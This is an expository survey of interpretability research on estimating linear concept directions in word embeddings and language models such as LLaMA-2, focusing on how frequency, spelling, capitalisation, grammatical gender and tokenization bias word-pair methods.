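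In a related experiment, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, deleted random sentences containing *he* until the word's count fell from about 12 million to 10,000, while *she* stayed nearly as frequent as before. In the GloVe vectors trained on this text, *war* and *battle* scored as more female than *hostess*. In word2vec, the effect was weaker and limited to frequent words.

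Wang, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Double-Hard Debias*, tested whether word frequency changes the pair differences themselves. They trained GloVe on a corpus of a billion words, then doubled the number of sentences containing *boy* and trained it again. The length of the *boy*–*girl* difference changed by 5.8%, compared with 1.8% for *man*–*woman*, whose words they had not targeted. The cosines between *boy*–*girl* and the other nine gender differences also changed more than the cosines among those nine. Doubling the frequency of *daughter* had a similar effect. These changes are real but small, and the 1.8% suggests that retraining alone would cause some of them. A frequency gap of ordinary size is more likely to change a gender direction slightly than to dominate it.

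Frequency differences may affect language directions more. According to Park and colleagues, 90% of LLaMA-2's training data is in English, so almost every English⇒French pair goes from a common token to a much rarer one. If a typical French word were a hundredth as frequent as its English translation, the log ratio would be −4.6, almost four times the gap between *he* and *she*. French⇒Spanish should be affected much less, because neither language is so much more common than the other.

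### Spelling and capital letters

Every regular English plural adds an *-s*, so spelling changes along with number in every pair of a list like *album*–*albums* (s = 1). The same is true of *-ed* in past forms and *un-* in pairs like *able*–*unable*. Models learn a good deal about how their tokens are spelled, even though they receive each token as a unit rather than as a string of letters. A list of regular plurals therefore cannot show whether a direction represents plurality, the final letter or both.

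Capital letters are easier to observe because each capitalised form has its own token. German capitalises all nouns, so a French⇒German list made only of common nouns would add a capital in every pair, as in *ami*–*Freund*. If the shift from capitalisation were as long as the shift from language, the estimated direction would have a cosine of 0.71 with lower⇒upper case. This is one simple way the overlap between language and capitalisation in LLaMA-2 could arise. In English⇒French, only some words lose a capital, mainly months, weekdays and the names of languages. If they made up a tenth of the list, the cosine with the capitalisation direction would be about −0.1.

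Leaving out nouns would avoid most of this bias, because German does not capitalize verbs, adjectives or adverbs. For example, the pair *déjà*–*bereits* ("already"), which Park and colleagues used in another experiment, is lower-case in both languages. However, a list without nouns would measure French⇒German on a narrower part of the vocabulary.

### Cognates and topics in translation pairs

French *musique* and Spanish *música* are cognates, which means they descend from the same word. Cognates are attractive as pairs because they usually have similar meanings, but their spellings also differ in regular ways. For example, many French words ending in *-tion* correspond to Spanish words ending in *-ción*. A direction estimated from many such pairs could partly represent these endings and fit translations that aren't cognates, like *chien*–*perro* ("dog"), less well. Testing the two kinds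 of pairs separately would show whether the direction depends on the endings.

Translating a word keeps its dictionary meaning but changes the kinds of text it appears in. French *ville* and English *town* mean nearly the same thing, but *ville* appears more often in text about France. If the model's vector for *ville* reflects this, the English⇒French direction partly represents a change of subject from the English-speaking world to the French-speaking one. The same applies to *école* and *school* or *loi* and *law*, so choosing other everyday words would not remove the bias. It may be impossible to say how much of this change is a hidden attribute and how much is part of the concept, because French speakers do write more about France.

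### Grammatical and social gender

Spanish and French assign a grammatical gender to every noun. Spanish *agua* ("water") is feminine and *mapa* ("map") is masculine, although neither has anything to do with women or men. Nearly all the word pairs that researchers would use to estimate a male⇒female direction also change grammatical gender, as *hombre*–*mujer* and *enfermero*–*enfermera* do, so s is close to 1.

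Grammatical gender strongly affects word vectors. Gonen, Kementchedjhieva and Goldberg (2019), in *How does Grammatical Gender Affect Noun Representations in Gender-Marking Languages?*, found that inanimate nouns of the same gender lie closer together than nouns of different genders. This happens because articles and adjectives change form to agree with a noun's gender, and a word's vector reflects the words around it. *Grammatical gender associations outweigh topical gender bias in crosslinguistic word embeddings* (2020) finds that these grammatical associations are larger than those from social stereotypes.

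Zhou, Shi and colleagues (2019), in *Examining Gender Bias in Languages with Grammatical Gender*, estimated separate directions for the two kinds of gender in static embeddings trained on Wikipedia:

- For social gender, which they call semantic, they applied principal component analysis to the differences between pairs such as *hombre* and *mujer*.
- For grammatical gender, they collected about 3,000 masculine and 3,000 feminine nouns. Most nouns have no partner of the other gender, so they used linear discriminant analysis instead of pair differences. The resulting direction predicted the gender of held-out nouns with 92% accuracy in Spanish and 83% in French.

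The cosine between the grammatical and social directions was 0.389, an angle of about 67 degrees. Zhou and colleagues then subtracted the grammatical part from the social direction. In a plot of selected Spanish words, most inanimate nouns, such as those for *map* and *spoon*, lay near zero on the corrected direction, while male and female occupation words lay on opposite sides of it. The female forms were further from zero than the male ones. They interpret this difference as a social bias that grammar does not explain.

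Grammatical gender also complicates the set *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine*. The English words differ only in social gender, but *roi* and *reine* differ in grammatical gender too. If the model encodes both kinds of gender, the vector from *roi* to *reine* is not parallel to the vector from *king* to *queen*, even if the model represents social gender identically in the two languages.

### Matching pairs and reversing the attribute

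The most direct remedy is to choose pairs whose words match on the hidden attribute. For frequency, a researcher could keep only pairs whose words have counts within, say, 20% of each other. Of the seven gender pairs in the frequency table, only *boy*–*girl* would remain. Matching on length works for some gender pairs but not for *album*–*albums*, because English adds a letter to form the plural. For English⇒French, matching on frequency would mean pairing common French words with rare English ones, which are seldom good translations.

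Balancing the list is often easier than matching every pair. If a fraction p of the pairs shift the attribute one way and a fraction q shift it equally far the other way, s becomes p − q. The log frequency ratios for *man*–*woman*, *boy*–*girl* and *male*–*female* average −0.02, so these three pairs are nearly balanced although only one is closely matched. However, the list has only three pairs, and Zhang and colleagues found one of them, *male*–*female*, close to useless for recognising the gender of animal names.

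In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026), an age direction computed from prompts such as "young woman" and "old man" also changed the gender of the person in the generated image. The paper's remedy is to request balanced pairs from the language model that writes the prompts. Adding the pair "young man" and "old woman", for instance, would reverse the gender change and keep the age change.

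Balancing the pairs makes the direction more accurate but their differences less parallel. In the simple model with c = 0.3, the average cosine between two pairs' differences is 0.17 if all the pairs shift the attribute the same way and 0.08 if half shift it each way. Selecting pairs for parallel differences would therefore favour the biased list. Balancing also requires pairs that shift the attribute the opposite way, and some attributes have none. Hardly any ordinary word gains a capital letter when translated from English to French, so the bias from *April*–*avril* can only be removed by dropping the pair.

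### Complete four-word sets

A stricter method is to cross the concept with the attribute, using sets that contain every combination of their values. For language and capitalisation, one such set is *house*, *House*, *maison* and *Maison*. The two directions are then

language = ½ [(maison − house) + (Maison − House)]

capitalisation = ½ [(House − house) + (Maison − maison)]

Each difference in the first line changes the language and keeps the capital constant, and each difference in the second does the reverse.

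Crossing also removes the spurious cosine of 0.5 between differences that share a word, such as *maison* − *house* and *House* − *house*. For the averages over the whole set, the dot product is

¼ (maison + Maison − house − House)·(House + Maison − house − maison)

If the four vectors are perpendicular and have the same length L, this equals ¼ (−L² + L² + L² − L²), which is zero. If directions from complete sets overlap, that is therefore much better evidence that the concepts themselves overlap.

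The same four words test whether the two changes simply add up. If they do,

Maison − House − maison + house

should be close to zero. For *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine*, the corresponding sum would contain whatever the model encodes about the grammatical gender of the French nouns.

Suitable words are hard to find. All four must be single tokens, and *princess* is not one in LLaMA-2. Some combinations don't exist in ordinary text, such as a German noun without its capital letter. Each added attribute also doubles the set, so crossing a concept with three attributes takes 16 words. Park and colleagues used the complete set *king*, *queen*, *King* and *Queen* to test their directions, but they estimated the directions from ordinary lists of word pairs.

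### Testing on irregular forms

When the hidden attribute always changes with the concept in the main list, a few exceptional words can still help separate the two. For example, *mouse*–*mice*, *foot*–*feet* and *child*–*children* form plurals without a final *-s*. A researcher can estimate the plural direction from regular nouns and measure how much the irregular pairs differ along it. Many of BATS's pairs with changed spelling, such as *wife*–*wives*, don't serve this purpose because their plurals still end in *-s*.

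The result also indicates the size of the bias. Suppose that the regular pairs shift the concept by v and the spelling by k u, where k is the length of the spelling shift relative to the concept's. The estimated direction is then (v + k u) / √(1 + k²). Regular pairs have an average projection of √(1 + k²) onto it, while irregular pairs, which shift only v, have 1 / √(1 + k²). Dividing the second by the first gives

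irregular / regular = 1 / (1 + k²)

Irregular plurals may project less far onto the estimated direction than regular ones do. The ratio of the two projections is the square of the cosine between the estimated and true directions. If irregular plurals project half as far, the cosine is 0.71. If they do not project at all, the estimated direction represents only the spelling.

The calculation assumes that *mice* differs from *mouse* in number exactly as *albums* differs from *album*. Irregular nouns are mostly old, common words, and some have extra senses, like the computer mouse, so their projections could be lower for other reasons. There are also few irregular nouns. A clearly positive result is therefore more informative than a weak one.

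Verbs allow the opposite check, since they add an *-s* without becoming plural. In "the dog barks" and "the dogs bark", the verb has the *-s* when the subject is singular. If the plural direction represented only number, *barks* should not score higher on it than *bark*. *Probing the Probes* applies similar reasoning to linear probes. It trains a deliberately wrong probe on features that accompany a concept but aren't necessary for it, then compares the ordinary probe with this one. The equivalent for word lists would be a direction estimated from third-person verbs that can't also be nouns, such as *accepts*.

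### Removing a measured attribute

If the attribute has a known direction u of length 1, a researcher can subtract the part of the estimate g that lies along it:

g′ = g − (g·u) u

In the simplest case, where g = v + s u and v and u are perpendicular, g′ is exactly v for any s. In Xenos and colleagues' experiment, removing the known topic direction raised the steering score from 0.306 to 0.583, slightly above the 0.565 from the balanced data.

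Xenos and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't use topic labels. It keeps only the directions along which examples of the target concept vary more than examples of other concepts. This reduced the cosine with the topic from 0.849 to 0.071 and reached a score of 0.543. But the method needs data for several other concepts, and it could discard part of the target concept if those concepts vary in the same way.

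Subtracting the hidden attribute's direction u also removes part of the concept direction v when the two true directions are not perpendicular. If their cosine is ρ, subtracting the u part from a perfect estimate of v leaves a direction whose cosine with v is √(1 − ρ²). Zhou and colleagues' value of 0.389 would give 0.92. Their correction turned the social gender direction by 23 degrees, but we cannot tell from the overlap alone whether this removed grammatical gender or some of the concept. They give the word for *woman* as an example from their grammatical list, so the direction they subtracted may have included some social gender.

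Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, avoided this by excluding nouns for people and animals. They used almost 6,000 inanimate nouns in each of Spanish and French and placed every noun in ten neutral sentence templates and in sentences from Wikipedia. They then subtracted the average vector for nouns of one gender from the average for the other, in four language models that, like BERT, compute a vector for each word in context.

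With vectors from the templates, removing this direction eliminated 96% to 99% of the gender gap between inanimate nouns and 8% to 24% of the gap between occupation words such as *profesor* and *profesora*. Part of the second reduction is intended, because the occupation words also differ in grammatical gender, but the experiment cannot show how much social gender was also removed.

Xiao and Li conclude that templates give the purest direction. Their results support this for inanimate nouns, where templates did better than unweighted Wikipedia sentences in all six combinations of language and model. On their combined score, which is also higher when the occupation gap is kept, the Wikipedia sentences did better in three of the six.

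Frequency raises the further problem of finding u. Wang and colleagues tried removing each of the main principal components of GloVe vectors before removing the gender direction, and chose the second component because removing it made male- and female-associated words hardest to tell apart. In a test of whether a program links pronouns to occupations by stereotype, the gap between stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences fell from 19.7 points to 7.7 on the harder type of sentence. But they selected the component for its effect on gender associations rather than its correlation with frequency, so it may contain something else. Liu and colleagues' direction, fitted to word counts, would be a better-defined choice for language models, though removing it would still take away part of frequent⇒infrequent, for which frequency is the concept itself.

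Gonen and colleagues neutralised the gender of the surrounding words before training the embeddings. This removed the effect of grammatical gender, which subtracting a direction had failed to do. The method required very careful use of software that analyses each language's word forms, and applying it to a large language model would mean retraining the model from scratch.

### Pairs built from a shared template

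Researchers who use sentences instead of words can control more of the differences within a pair by writing both sentences from one template, as Itai and colleagues did for abstention. Earlier studies took harmful requests from a collection of attacks and harmless ones from a collection of everyday instructions, so the two sets also differed in style and subject.

Their new dataset covers three reasons to abstain. A language model, Kimi-K3, replaced the decisive phrase in each source question with a slot, then filled it with a phrase of the opposite kind and, where possible, the same type, such as a person or a place. "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?" became ambiguous without "2006". A question about a real novel became unanswerable when the novel's title was replaced with an invented one, and instructions for picking a lock became instructions for planning meals.

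Simple rules and a second pass by Kimi-K3 then removed pairs that differed in unintended ways. Nearly all of the 1,200 ambiguous pairs passed, but only 767 of 1,000 pairs about invented things and 377 of 500 about harmful requests did. For two of the three concepts, about a quarter of a strong model's first attempts were unusable, which is a reason to be cautious about unchecked word pairs. Kimi-K3 also checked its own pairs, so errors it tends to make may remain.

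Itai and colleagues computed each direction from 64 pairs. The template directions had a stronger effect, as the bias calculation predicts, and the difference was noticeable even when the researchers added only a small amount. All directions had length 1, so a direction v + u contains only 0.71 units of the concept, and a researcher would have to add 1.41 times as much of it to get the same change.

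A template controls only the words outside the slot. Removing "2006" to make a question ambiguous also makes it shorter. Picking locks and planning meals differ in subject as well as harmfulness. A closer pair might contrast picking the lock on a stranger's door with picking the lock on one's own.

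## Words and concepts that the pairs leave out

Every pair in the 27-concept set consists of two words that are single tokens in LLaMA-2. Park and colleagues dropped any pair containing a word in several pieces, such as *princess*. The model writes *princess* in two steps:

P(princess | x) = P(prin | x) × P(cess | x, prin)

If *prince* is a single token, the log-odds of the two words after the text x are

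log [P(princess | x) / P(prince | x)] = λ(x)·(γ(prin) − γ(prince)) + log P(cess | x, prin)

One difference vector and one context vector determine the log-odds between *king* and *queen*. The log-odds between *prince* and *princess* include an extra term, which depends on a second context vector that the model computes only after the token *prin*. This pair therefore has no difference vector that could be evidence for or against a shared gender direction.

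### Which words pass the filter

A typical tokenizer builds its vocabulary by starting from single characters and repeatedly merging the two neighbouring pieces that occur together most often in a sample of text, until the vocabulary is full. Frequent words end up whole, and rarer ones stay in pieces. Short words also need fewer merges. LLaMA-2's vocabulary is small and its training text is mostly English, so few long or non-English words have their own token.

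Some types of pair are lost much more often than others. Each relation in BATS has 50 pairs, so the number left in the 27-concept set shows roughly what fraction was kept.

| Type of pair | Pairs in the BATS lists used | Pairs left | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflection | 500 | 291 | 58% |
| Meaning (gender, colours, parts) | 150 | 45 | 30% |
| Derivation | 300 | 62 | 21% |

The shares are approximate, partly because BATS accepts several answers for some words. Derivation probably has the lowest share of surviving pairs because prefixes and suffixes make words longer, and both *compile* and *compilation* have to be single tokens. Four of the ten derivational relations in BATS are missing from the set, perhaps because hardly any of their pairs survived. Among adjectives, 19 comparatives are left but only 9 superlatives.

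The single-token requirement is harder to meet for larger sets of words. If each word on a list has a 60% chance of being a single token, independently of the others, then about 36% of pairs would meet it, compared with only 13% of the four-word sets that would separate a concept from a hidden attribute.

The remaining words are mostly common ones, which may behave more regularly than the rest. If the link Merullo and others found between linearity and how often words occur together also holds for unembedding vectors, the 11 remaining gender pairs overstate how linear gender is across the vocabulary.

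In languages other than English, some words are tokens that also serve as pieces of English words. For example, *est* is a French word and also a piece of *estuary*. The filter cannot remove these tokens, and it probably makes them a larger share of the French list, because the French words that pass are mostly short, and short strings of letters are the most likely to double as pieces of English words.

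### One concept, different words

Acharya and colleagues used the same 27 concepts for 17 newer models, with vocabularies of 32,000 to 256,000 tokens. They report 4 to 228 pairs per concept, compared with 4 to 63 for LLaMA-2. Larger vocabularies would let more words through the filter, which can explain at most part of the increase. The paper gives a single range for all 17 models, although their vocabularies differ eightfold, and no BATS relation has more than 50 pairs, so a list of 228 must come largely from another source.

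A likelier reason is that most of the directions did not need the filter. Acharya and colleagues showed each word to the model on its own and pooled its internal vectors, which works for a multi-token word like *princess* as well as a single-token word like *queen*. They state a single-token limit only for a separate test on unembedding vectors. The longest list could then be country⇒capital, since a file of world capitals would supply roughly 200 pairs before filtering, and only 15 passed the filter with LLaMA-2's vocabulary. The shortest list would still have four pairs because English has few pronouns and they are short.

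The paper doesn't confirm this, and one detail conflicts with it. In a steering experiment, nine of the 27 concepts had no usable direction in Gemma-2-2B, which Acharya and colleagues attribute to Gemma's tokenizer splitting words in the pairs. That explanation would make sense only if a single-token filter also applied to the internal vectors. Even then, the result would be surprising, because Gemma has the largest vocabulary in the study, while Mistral-7B, with one of the smallest, had usable directions for all 27 concepts.

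Researchers who filter the pairs separately for each model can therefore test two models on male⇒female using different words. Suppose the first model's vocabulary leaves 11 pairs and the second's leaves 30. Under the simple model used earlier for the number of pairs, with c = 0.3 for both, the cosine between the estimated and true directions would be 0.72 in the first model and 0.86 in the second. Related concepts would then seem to overlap more in the second model, even if the two represent gender equally well. The 19 extra pairs would also contain rarer words, which might reduce the agreement between pairs.

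A fair comparison would use only words that are single tokens in every model. This would shorten the list, since the smallest vocabulary would limit which words could be used for all the models.

### Vectors for words in several pieces

The simplest way to include *princess* is to average the unembedding vectors of its pieces. Valois, Souza and colleagues (2024) object in *Frame Representation Hypothesis* that averaging loses the order of the pieces. Gemma 2 splits the English verb *admit* into *ad* and *mit*, and the Spanish word *mitad* ("half") into *mit* and *ad*, so the two words would have the same average. Such reversals are presumably rare. A more common problem is that pieces have other uses. For example, *ad* is also short for *advertisement* and begins *adventure*.

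Valois and colleagues represent a word as the ordered sequence of its pieces' unembedding vectors. They call the sequence a frame, provided that the vectors are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. For a word A with k pieces and a word B with m pieces, they define the correlation

ρ(A, B) = (a₁·b₁ + a₂·b₂ + …) / √(km)

The sum adds the causal inner products of the vectors at matching positions in the two words, and it stops at the end of the shorter word. If the vectors for *ad* and *mit* are perpendicular and have length 1, *admit* and *mitad* have a correlation of 0. Averaging each word's vectors would instead give a cosine of 1, because averaging ignores order.

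The formula is less helpful when words share a piece in the same position. *Ad* and *admit* have a correlation of 1/√2, or about 0.71, although their meanings are unrelated, and averaging gives the same value. The formula is also less helpful when words differ in length. For example, the correlation between *queen* and *princess* depends on *prin* but not on *cess*.

The method's main advantage is its coverage. Valois and colleagues used it to estimate more than 100,000 concepts from the Open Multilingual WordNet, which links WordNet's meanings to words in many languages. They estimated each concept from the words that share a meaning. For most models, less than 1% of the database's entries are single tokens. The share is higher for everyday English, because the database also includes other languages and multi-word expressions.

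The evidence that frames suit the models is weaker. More than 99% of words had linearly independent vectors, but three or four random vectors in a space of thousands of dimensions would almost always be independent too. Words also projected positively onto the frames of their own concepts, while random frames projected close to zero. But the test covered all the words in the database, and including the words that determined the concept frames is enough to produce positive values. For example, the average of four perpendicular vectors of equal length has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them.

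Valois and colleagues also used frames to steer text. At each step, they picked the token that best matched a concept, such as *woman* minus *man*, from the model's k most likely next tokens. In Llama 3.1 70B, the text moved further towards the concept as k increased. They measured this movement by projecting onto the same frame they used to choose tokens, so the result isn't independent evidence that the frame represents gender.

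### Reading the model's own vector for a word

A model also combines the pieces of a word, mostly at the position of the last piece. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, tested how often this produces a vector for the whole word. They split single-token words into pieces, such as *cats* into *ca* and *ts*, and compared the internal vector at the last piece with LLaMA-2's input token vectors. At layer 15, the nearest token vector was that of the original word in more than 80% of cases.

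Words that are always split into pieces have no stored vector for such a comparison. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the internal vector into a word-repetition prompt and checked whether the model wrote the right word. Vectors from layers 5 to 7 worked for 64% of the words, but for 22.6%, no layer gave a vector that worked. Using internal vectors would therefore bring in most of the missing words, but those still left out may not be random.

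Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, trained a probe on early-layer vectors to detect whether the model had combined a word's pieces successfully, with an AUROC of 0.94 to 0.97. In LLaMA-2-7B, the combining happens in layer 1, in two stages. Attention carries information from the earlier pieces to the last one, and the feed-forward network then merges it with the last piece's own vector. Across twelve models, the process took between one and ten layers, depending largely on how the model encodes token positions, so a researcher can't assume that the same layer suits every model.

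Acharya and colleagues take their directions from the final layer, and a different layer might give different directions. In the experiment with *cats*, the match with the original word peaked and then declined in later layers, possibly because those layers shift to predicting the next token. If so, the final-layer vector at *prin* would mostly reflect the prediction of *cess*, and pooling would mix that prediction into the vector for *princess*.

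Kaplan and colleagues also used the combined vectors to add whole words to a model's input and output vocabulary without retraining it, and the model predicted text as well as before. This suggests a way to give *princess* an output vector and include it in a leave-one-out test. The test would then partly measure how well that vector was constructed, because the model did not learn it in training.

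### Categories such as "animal"

Categories such as "animal" have no counterfactual pairs at all, so longer words don't help with them. Park et al. instead define an ideal vector for "animal". Adding it to the context vector should make animal words more likely without making *dog* more likely relative to *cat*, so every animal word must have the same dot product with it. Park et al. prove that, with a suitable choice of origin, every other word then has a dot product of zero.

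To estimate the vector, they whiten the vocabulary's vectors, centre them on zero and select the words that WordNet places in the category. If m is the average of these words' vectors and C is their covariance, the direction is

direction ∝ C⁻¹m

The vector's length is the average projection of the category's words onto the vector's direction. The formula is a variant of linear discriminant analysis, so it makes the words' projections more alike.

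Suppose four animal words have the vectors (1, 0), (3, 0), (1, 4) and (3, 4). Their average is (2, 2), and they vary twice as much in the second dimension as in the first. The formula gives a direction proportional to (2, 0.5), which lies mainly along the first dimension. If the projections onto this direction are scaled to average 1, they range from 0.4 to 1.6. Along the plain average, they would range from 0.25 to 1.75.

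Park et al. tested their 593 noun categories in Gemma-2B by estimating each category's vector from 70% of its words. For most categories, the remaining words scored near 1 on average, and random words scored near 0. When the researchers shuffled the vectors among the tokens, the remaining words also scored around 0, so the category vectors capture something that the words in a category share.

Random tokens include verbs, names and fragments of words, so the difference between them and animal words could be partly that animal words are English nouns, not only that they name animals. The held-out words may also be less independent of the training words than they seem. Park et al. included plurals and capitalised forms, so *dog* could be in the training set and *dogs* in the test set unless they kept all forms of each noun together.

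Subtracting one category vector from another gives a contrast such as plant⇒animal without any word pairs. Adding this contrast to the context vector raised the log-odds of animal words over plant words by 5.1 on average. The log-odds of reptile words over mammal words barely changed on average (−0.06), as the theory predicts, but the standard deviation was 1.2. The relative odds therefore rose or fell by a factor of about three for many individual pairs of a mammal and a reptile.

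The single-token filter still applies to this method, because the minimum of 50 words per category counts only words in Gemma's vocabulary. The filter is less strict than it is for pairs, because a word can stay even if no partner passes. But a noun can appear in four forms (*dog*, *dogs*, *Dog* and *Dogs*), so a category could reach the minimum with as few as 13 nouns.

### Truthfulness and pairs of prompts

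Truthfulness belongs to whole statements. "The earth is flat" is false, but none of its words is false by itself. The contrasting prompts that Nguyen and Leng use in place of word pairs can express such a concept. If dᵢ is the difference between the internal vectors for the two prompts in pair i, their estimate is

direction ∝ Σ dᵢ / ‖dᵢ‖

This is the average of differences rescaled to length 1, which was the least affected by the outlier in the invented gender example. Nguyen and Leng derive it from the von Mises–Fisher distribution, a counterpart of the bell curve for directions. It assigns a vector x of length 1 a probability density proportional to exp(κ μ·x), where μ is the central direction and κ measures how tightly the vectors cluster around it. For a set of rescaled differences xᵢ, the part of the log-likelihood that depends on μ is

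κ μ·Σxᵢ

The likelihood is largest when μ points the same way as the sum, so the sum is the maximum-likelihood estimate. The derivation assumes that errors scatter evenly around μ. A hidden attribute that changes in every pair would shift μ itself, so summing the pairs would not remove its effect.

For truthfulness, Nguyen and Leng used only six questions, each with a true and a false answer. They then used the direction to pick the true answers in TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions with tempting false answers. Average accuracy across three LLaMA-2 chat models was 62.3%, compared with 60.7% for a direction from PCA and 32.3% when the models answered in the standard way. Most of the improvement came from reading the internal vectors, and little from the new estimator. The estimator's directions were also very similar to those from the plain average difference, so the small advantage over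 PCA is hardly evidence that the rescaling helps.

The direction could partly represent writing style, because a LLaMA-2 chat model wrote the six false answers. But the benchmark's own false answers come from a different source, so style is unlikely to explain the whole result.

Nguyen and Leng also applied the estimator to three of Park and colleagues' word lists, treating each word followed by a space as a short prompt. They read the vector at the space, so the procedure would work equally well for multi-token words such as *princess*, but the lists contained only single-token words. At LLaMA-2's last layer, the gender direction made *queen* more likely relative to *king*, and the capitalisation direction made *King* more likely relative to *king*. The PCA directions had the opposite effects. A principal component has no fixed sign, which could explain both failures but not why the PCA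 direction for French⇒Spanish changed capitalisation.

### What a claim of linearity has to specify

These methods measure different things, even when the concept has the same name. The table lists four studies that estimated a gender direction.

| Study | Model | Vectors | Words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | LLaMA-2-7B | Unembedding | 11 single-token pairs |
| Acharya and colleagues | 17 newer models | Internal, final layer | A version of the same list, apparently without the filter |
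| Valois and colleagues | Llama 3.1 and others | Unembedding, one per piece | WordNet entries for *woman* and *man* |
| Nguyen and Leng | LLaMA-2-7B | Internal, last layer, after the word | The list from the first row |

Lee and colleagues argue that such results can't simply count as evidence for one general hypothesis. Counterexamples such as the circular representation of weekdays show that the strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that models represent all features as directions, is false. The weak version, that models represent some features this way, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the features they meant.

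Evidence about one feature doesn't apply to another, even if both have the same name. Lee and colleagues contrast the gender of *king* and *queen* with gender bias in sentences such as "I asked the nurse a question", which a 2024 study examined in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. Evidence from one model also doesn't automatically apply to a new model with different training data or design.

Their solution is to make each claim about one model M, one location l in it, one feature f and one dataset D. The model represents the feature linearly if some matrix W and vector b satisfy

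average over D of loss(W v(x) + b, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here v(x) is the model's vector at location l for the input x, f(x) is the correct value of the feature, and ε is the error the researcher will tolerate. The claim that the model uses this representation needs a separate test, in which a researcher changes the vector and checks that the output changes accordingly.

The definition makes claims testable, but short word lists satisfy it too easily, because some W and b can almost always classify the words of the 11 gender pairs without error. D must therefore be a wider population than the words used for the estimate, such as all English nouns with male and female forms. The surviving pairs are then a sample from D, biased by the single-token filter.

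If a researcher instead defines the dataset D as the pairs that pass the filter, D depends on the model M. Replacing LLaMA-2 with Gemma would then change both the model and the dataset, and either could cause a difference in the results. Running Gemma on both LLaMA-2's 11 pairs and its own longer list would help separate the two effects, if all 22 words are also single tokens in Gemma.

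## Whether the directions hold in running text and inside the model

Most tests of word-pair directions compare word vectors with one another. A language model uses those vectors to predict the next word of a text, so a concept direction should also carry information about texts. Park and colleagues tested this on LLaMA-2 by using a language direction to distinguish French passages from Spanish ones, and by adding a gender direction to context vectors to change the predicted word from *king* to *queen*. Both experiments worked, although part of each result follows from the algebra of the model's last step.

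### French and Spanish passages

Park and colleagues took 218 passages from French Wikipedia and 214 from Spanish Wikipedia, of random lengths and not translations of one another. For each passage x, they computed λ(x)·γ̄, the dot product of the context vector and the French⇒Spanish direction. The theory predicts a negative number for French and a positive one for Spanish, so unlike a trained probe, this test has no threshold to fit.

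The two languages separated as predicted, but the male⇒female direction did not separate them. The researchers repeated the test with all 27 directions, and again on English and French passages. They published histograms but no accuracy figures.

This test is easier to pass than it looks. The direction is a rescaled average of pair differences, and the dot product of a context vector with one pair's difference is that pair's log-odds. For the average difference γ̃ this gives

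λ(x)·γ̃ = (1/n) Σ log [P(yᵢ(1) | x) / P(yᵢ(0) | x)]

The projection is therefore the average log-odds of the list's 35 Spanish words over their French partners, up to a positive factor. In French text, this average will be negative for any model that gives higher probability to the French words, even if the 35 differences are all perpendicular to one another. The male⇒female projection is likewise the average log-odds of words such as *actress* over words such as *actor*, and there is little reason for that to depend on whether the passage is French or Spanish.

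The direction works as a language detector, but this adds little to the evidence that the pairs are parallel. A stricter test would use passages in only one language, leave out one pair, compute the projection from the remaining pairs, and check whether the model gives the missing pair's Spanish word higher odds in passages with a higher projection.

Marinov and colleagues repeated the Wikipedia test on three newer models. In Qwen3-4B, directions involving French or Spanish separated French passages from Spanish ones, while male⇒female and German⇒English left them largely overlapping. Italian⇒Portuguese also separated them to some extent, although neither language was in the passages. They attribute this to structure that related languages share, but shared words could be enough to explain it. For example, "table" is *mesa* in both Spanish and Portuguese but *tavolo* in Italian, so a Spanish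 passage would favour *mesa* because it is also a Spanish word.

### Turning a word direction into a context direction

Changing a concept in the output requires adding a vector to λ(x), and one could look for that vector in pairs of texts. Park and colleagues give the example of "He is the monarch of England," and the same words with "She". Their definition requires the two texts to differ in the probability of the target concept and to agree on every concept separable from it. Such pairs are hard to find. Even in this example, "She" makes *Elizabeth* and *Victoria* more likely, which also makes particular centuries more likely.

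They instead convert the direction they already have from word pairs:

λ̄ = Σ⁻¹γ̄

Σ is the covariance matrix used in the causal inner product. The earlier four-word vocabulary of *king*, *queen*, *roi* and *reine*, with a gender step of (2, 0) and a language step of (2, 2), shows why converting a step with Σ⁻¹ matters. Adding the gender step itself to a context vector raises the log-odds of *queen* over *king* by 4, but it also raises the log-odds of *roi* over *king* by 4. Multiplying the gender step by Σ⁻¹ gives (2, −2). Adding that vector still raises the log-odds of *queen* over *king* by 4 but leaves those of *roi* over *king* unchanged.

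### Fifteen prompts for "king"

GPT-4 wrote openings whose next word should be *king*, and the researchers kept the 15 for which *king* was LLaMA-2's most likely next word. These include "Long live the", "Arthur was a legendary" and "He sat on the throne, the". The researchers then added the converted direction of each of the 27 concepts with a strength t between 0 and 0.4 and measured the log-odds of *queen* over *king* and of *King* over *king*.

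The male⇒female direction raised the first and left the second roughly constant. The paper also presents lower⇒upper, which should change only the capital letter, and French⇒Spanish, which should change neither, and describes the results as confirming expectations.

The number of prompts matters less than it seems. Adding t λ̄ for a concept C changes the log-odds of *queen* over *king* by

t γ̄_C·Σ⁻¹[γ(queen) − γ(king)]

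The prompt does not appear in this expression, so the change in log-odds is the same for all 15 prompts and would be the same for any other text. The change equals the strength t times the causal inner product of the concept direction and the difference between the two words. The leave-one-out test measures the same product, but on pairs excluded from the estimate of the direction, whereas *king*–*queen* was probably among the 11 pairs used to estimate the gender direction. If the product were 10, a strength of 0.4 would add 4 to the log-odds, multiplying the odds of *queen* relative to *king* by about 55. The 15 prompts therefore provide only one check of the geometry of four words (*king*, *queen*, *King* and *Queen*).

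The derivation doesn't guarantee that *queen* will be more likely than every other token, so the new information is how it ranks against the rest of the vocabulary. These are the five most likely next tokens after "Long live the" as the strength of the gender direction increases. The underscore is probably the token for a space.

| Strength t | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
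| 0 | *king* | *King* | *Queen* | *queen* | _ |
| 0.1 | *Queen* | *queen* | *king* | *King* | _ |
| 0.2 | *queen* | *Queen* | _ | *lady* | *king* |
| 0.3 | *queen* | *Queen* | *lady* | *woman* | *women* |
| 0.4 | *queen* | *Queen* | *lady* | *woman* | *women* |

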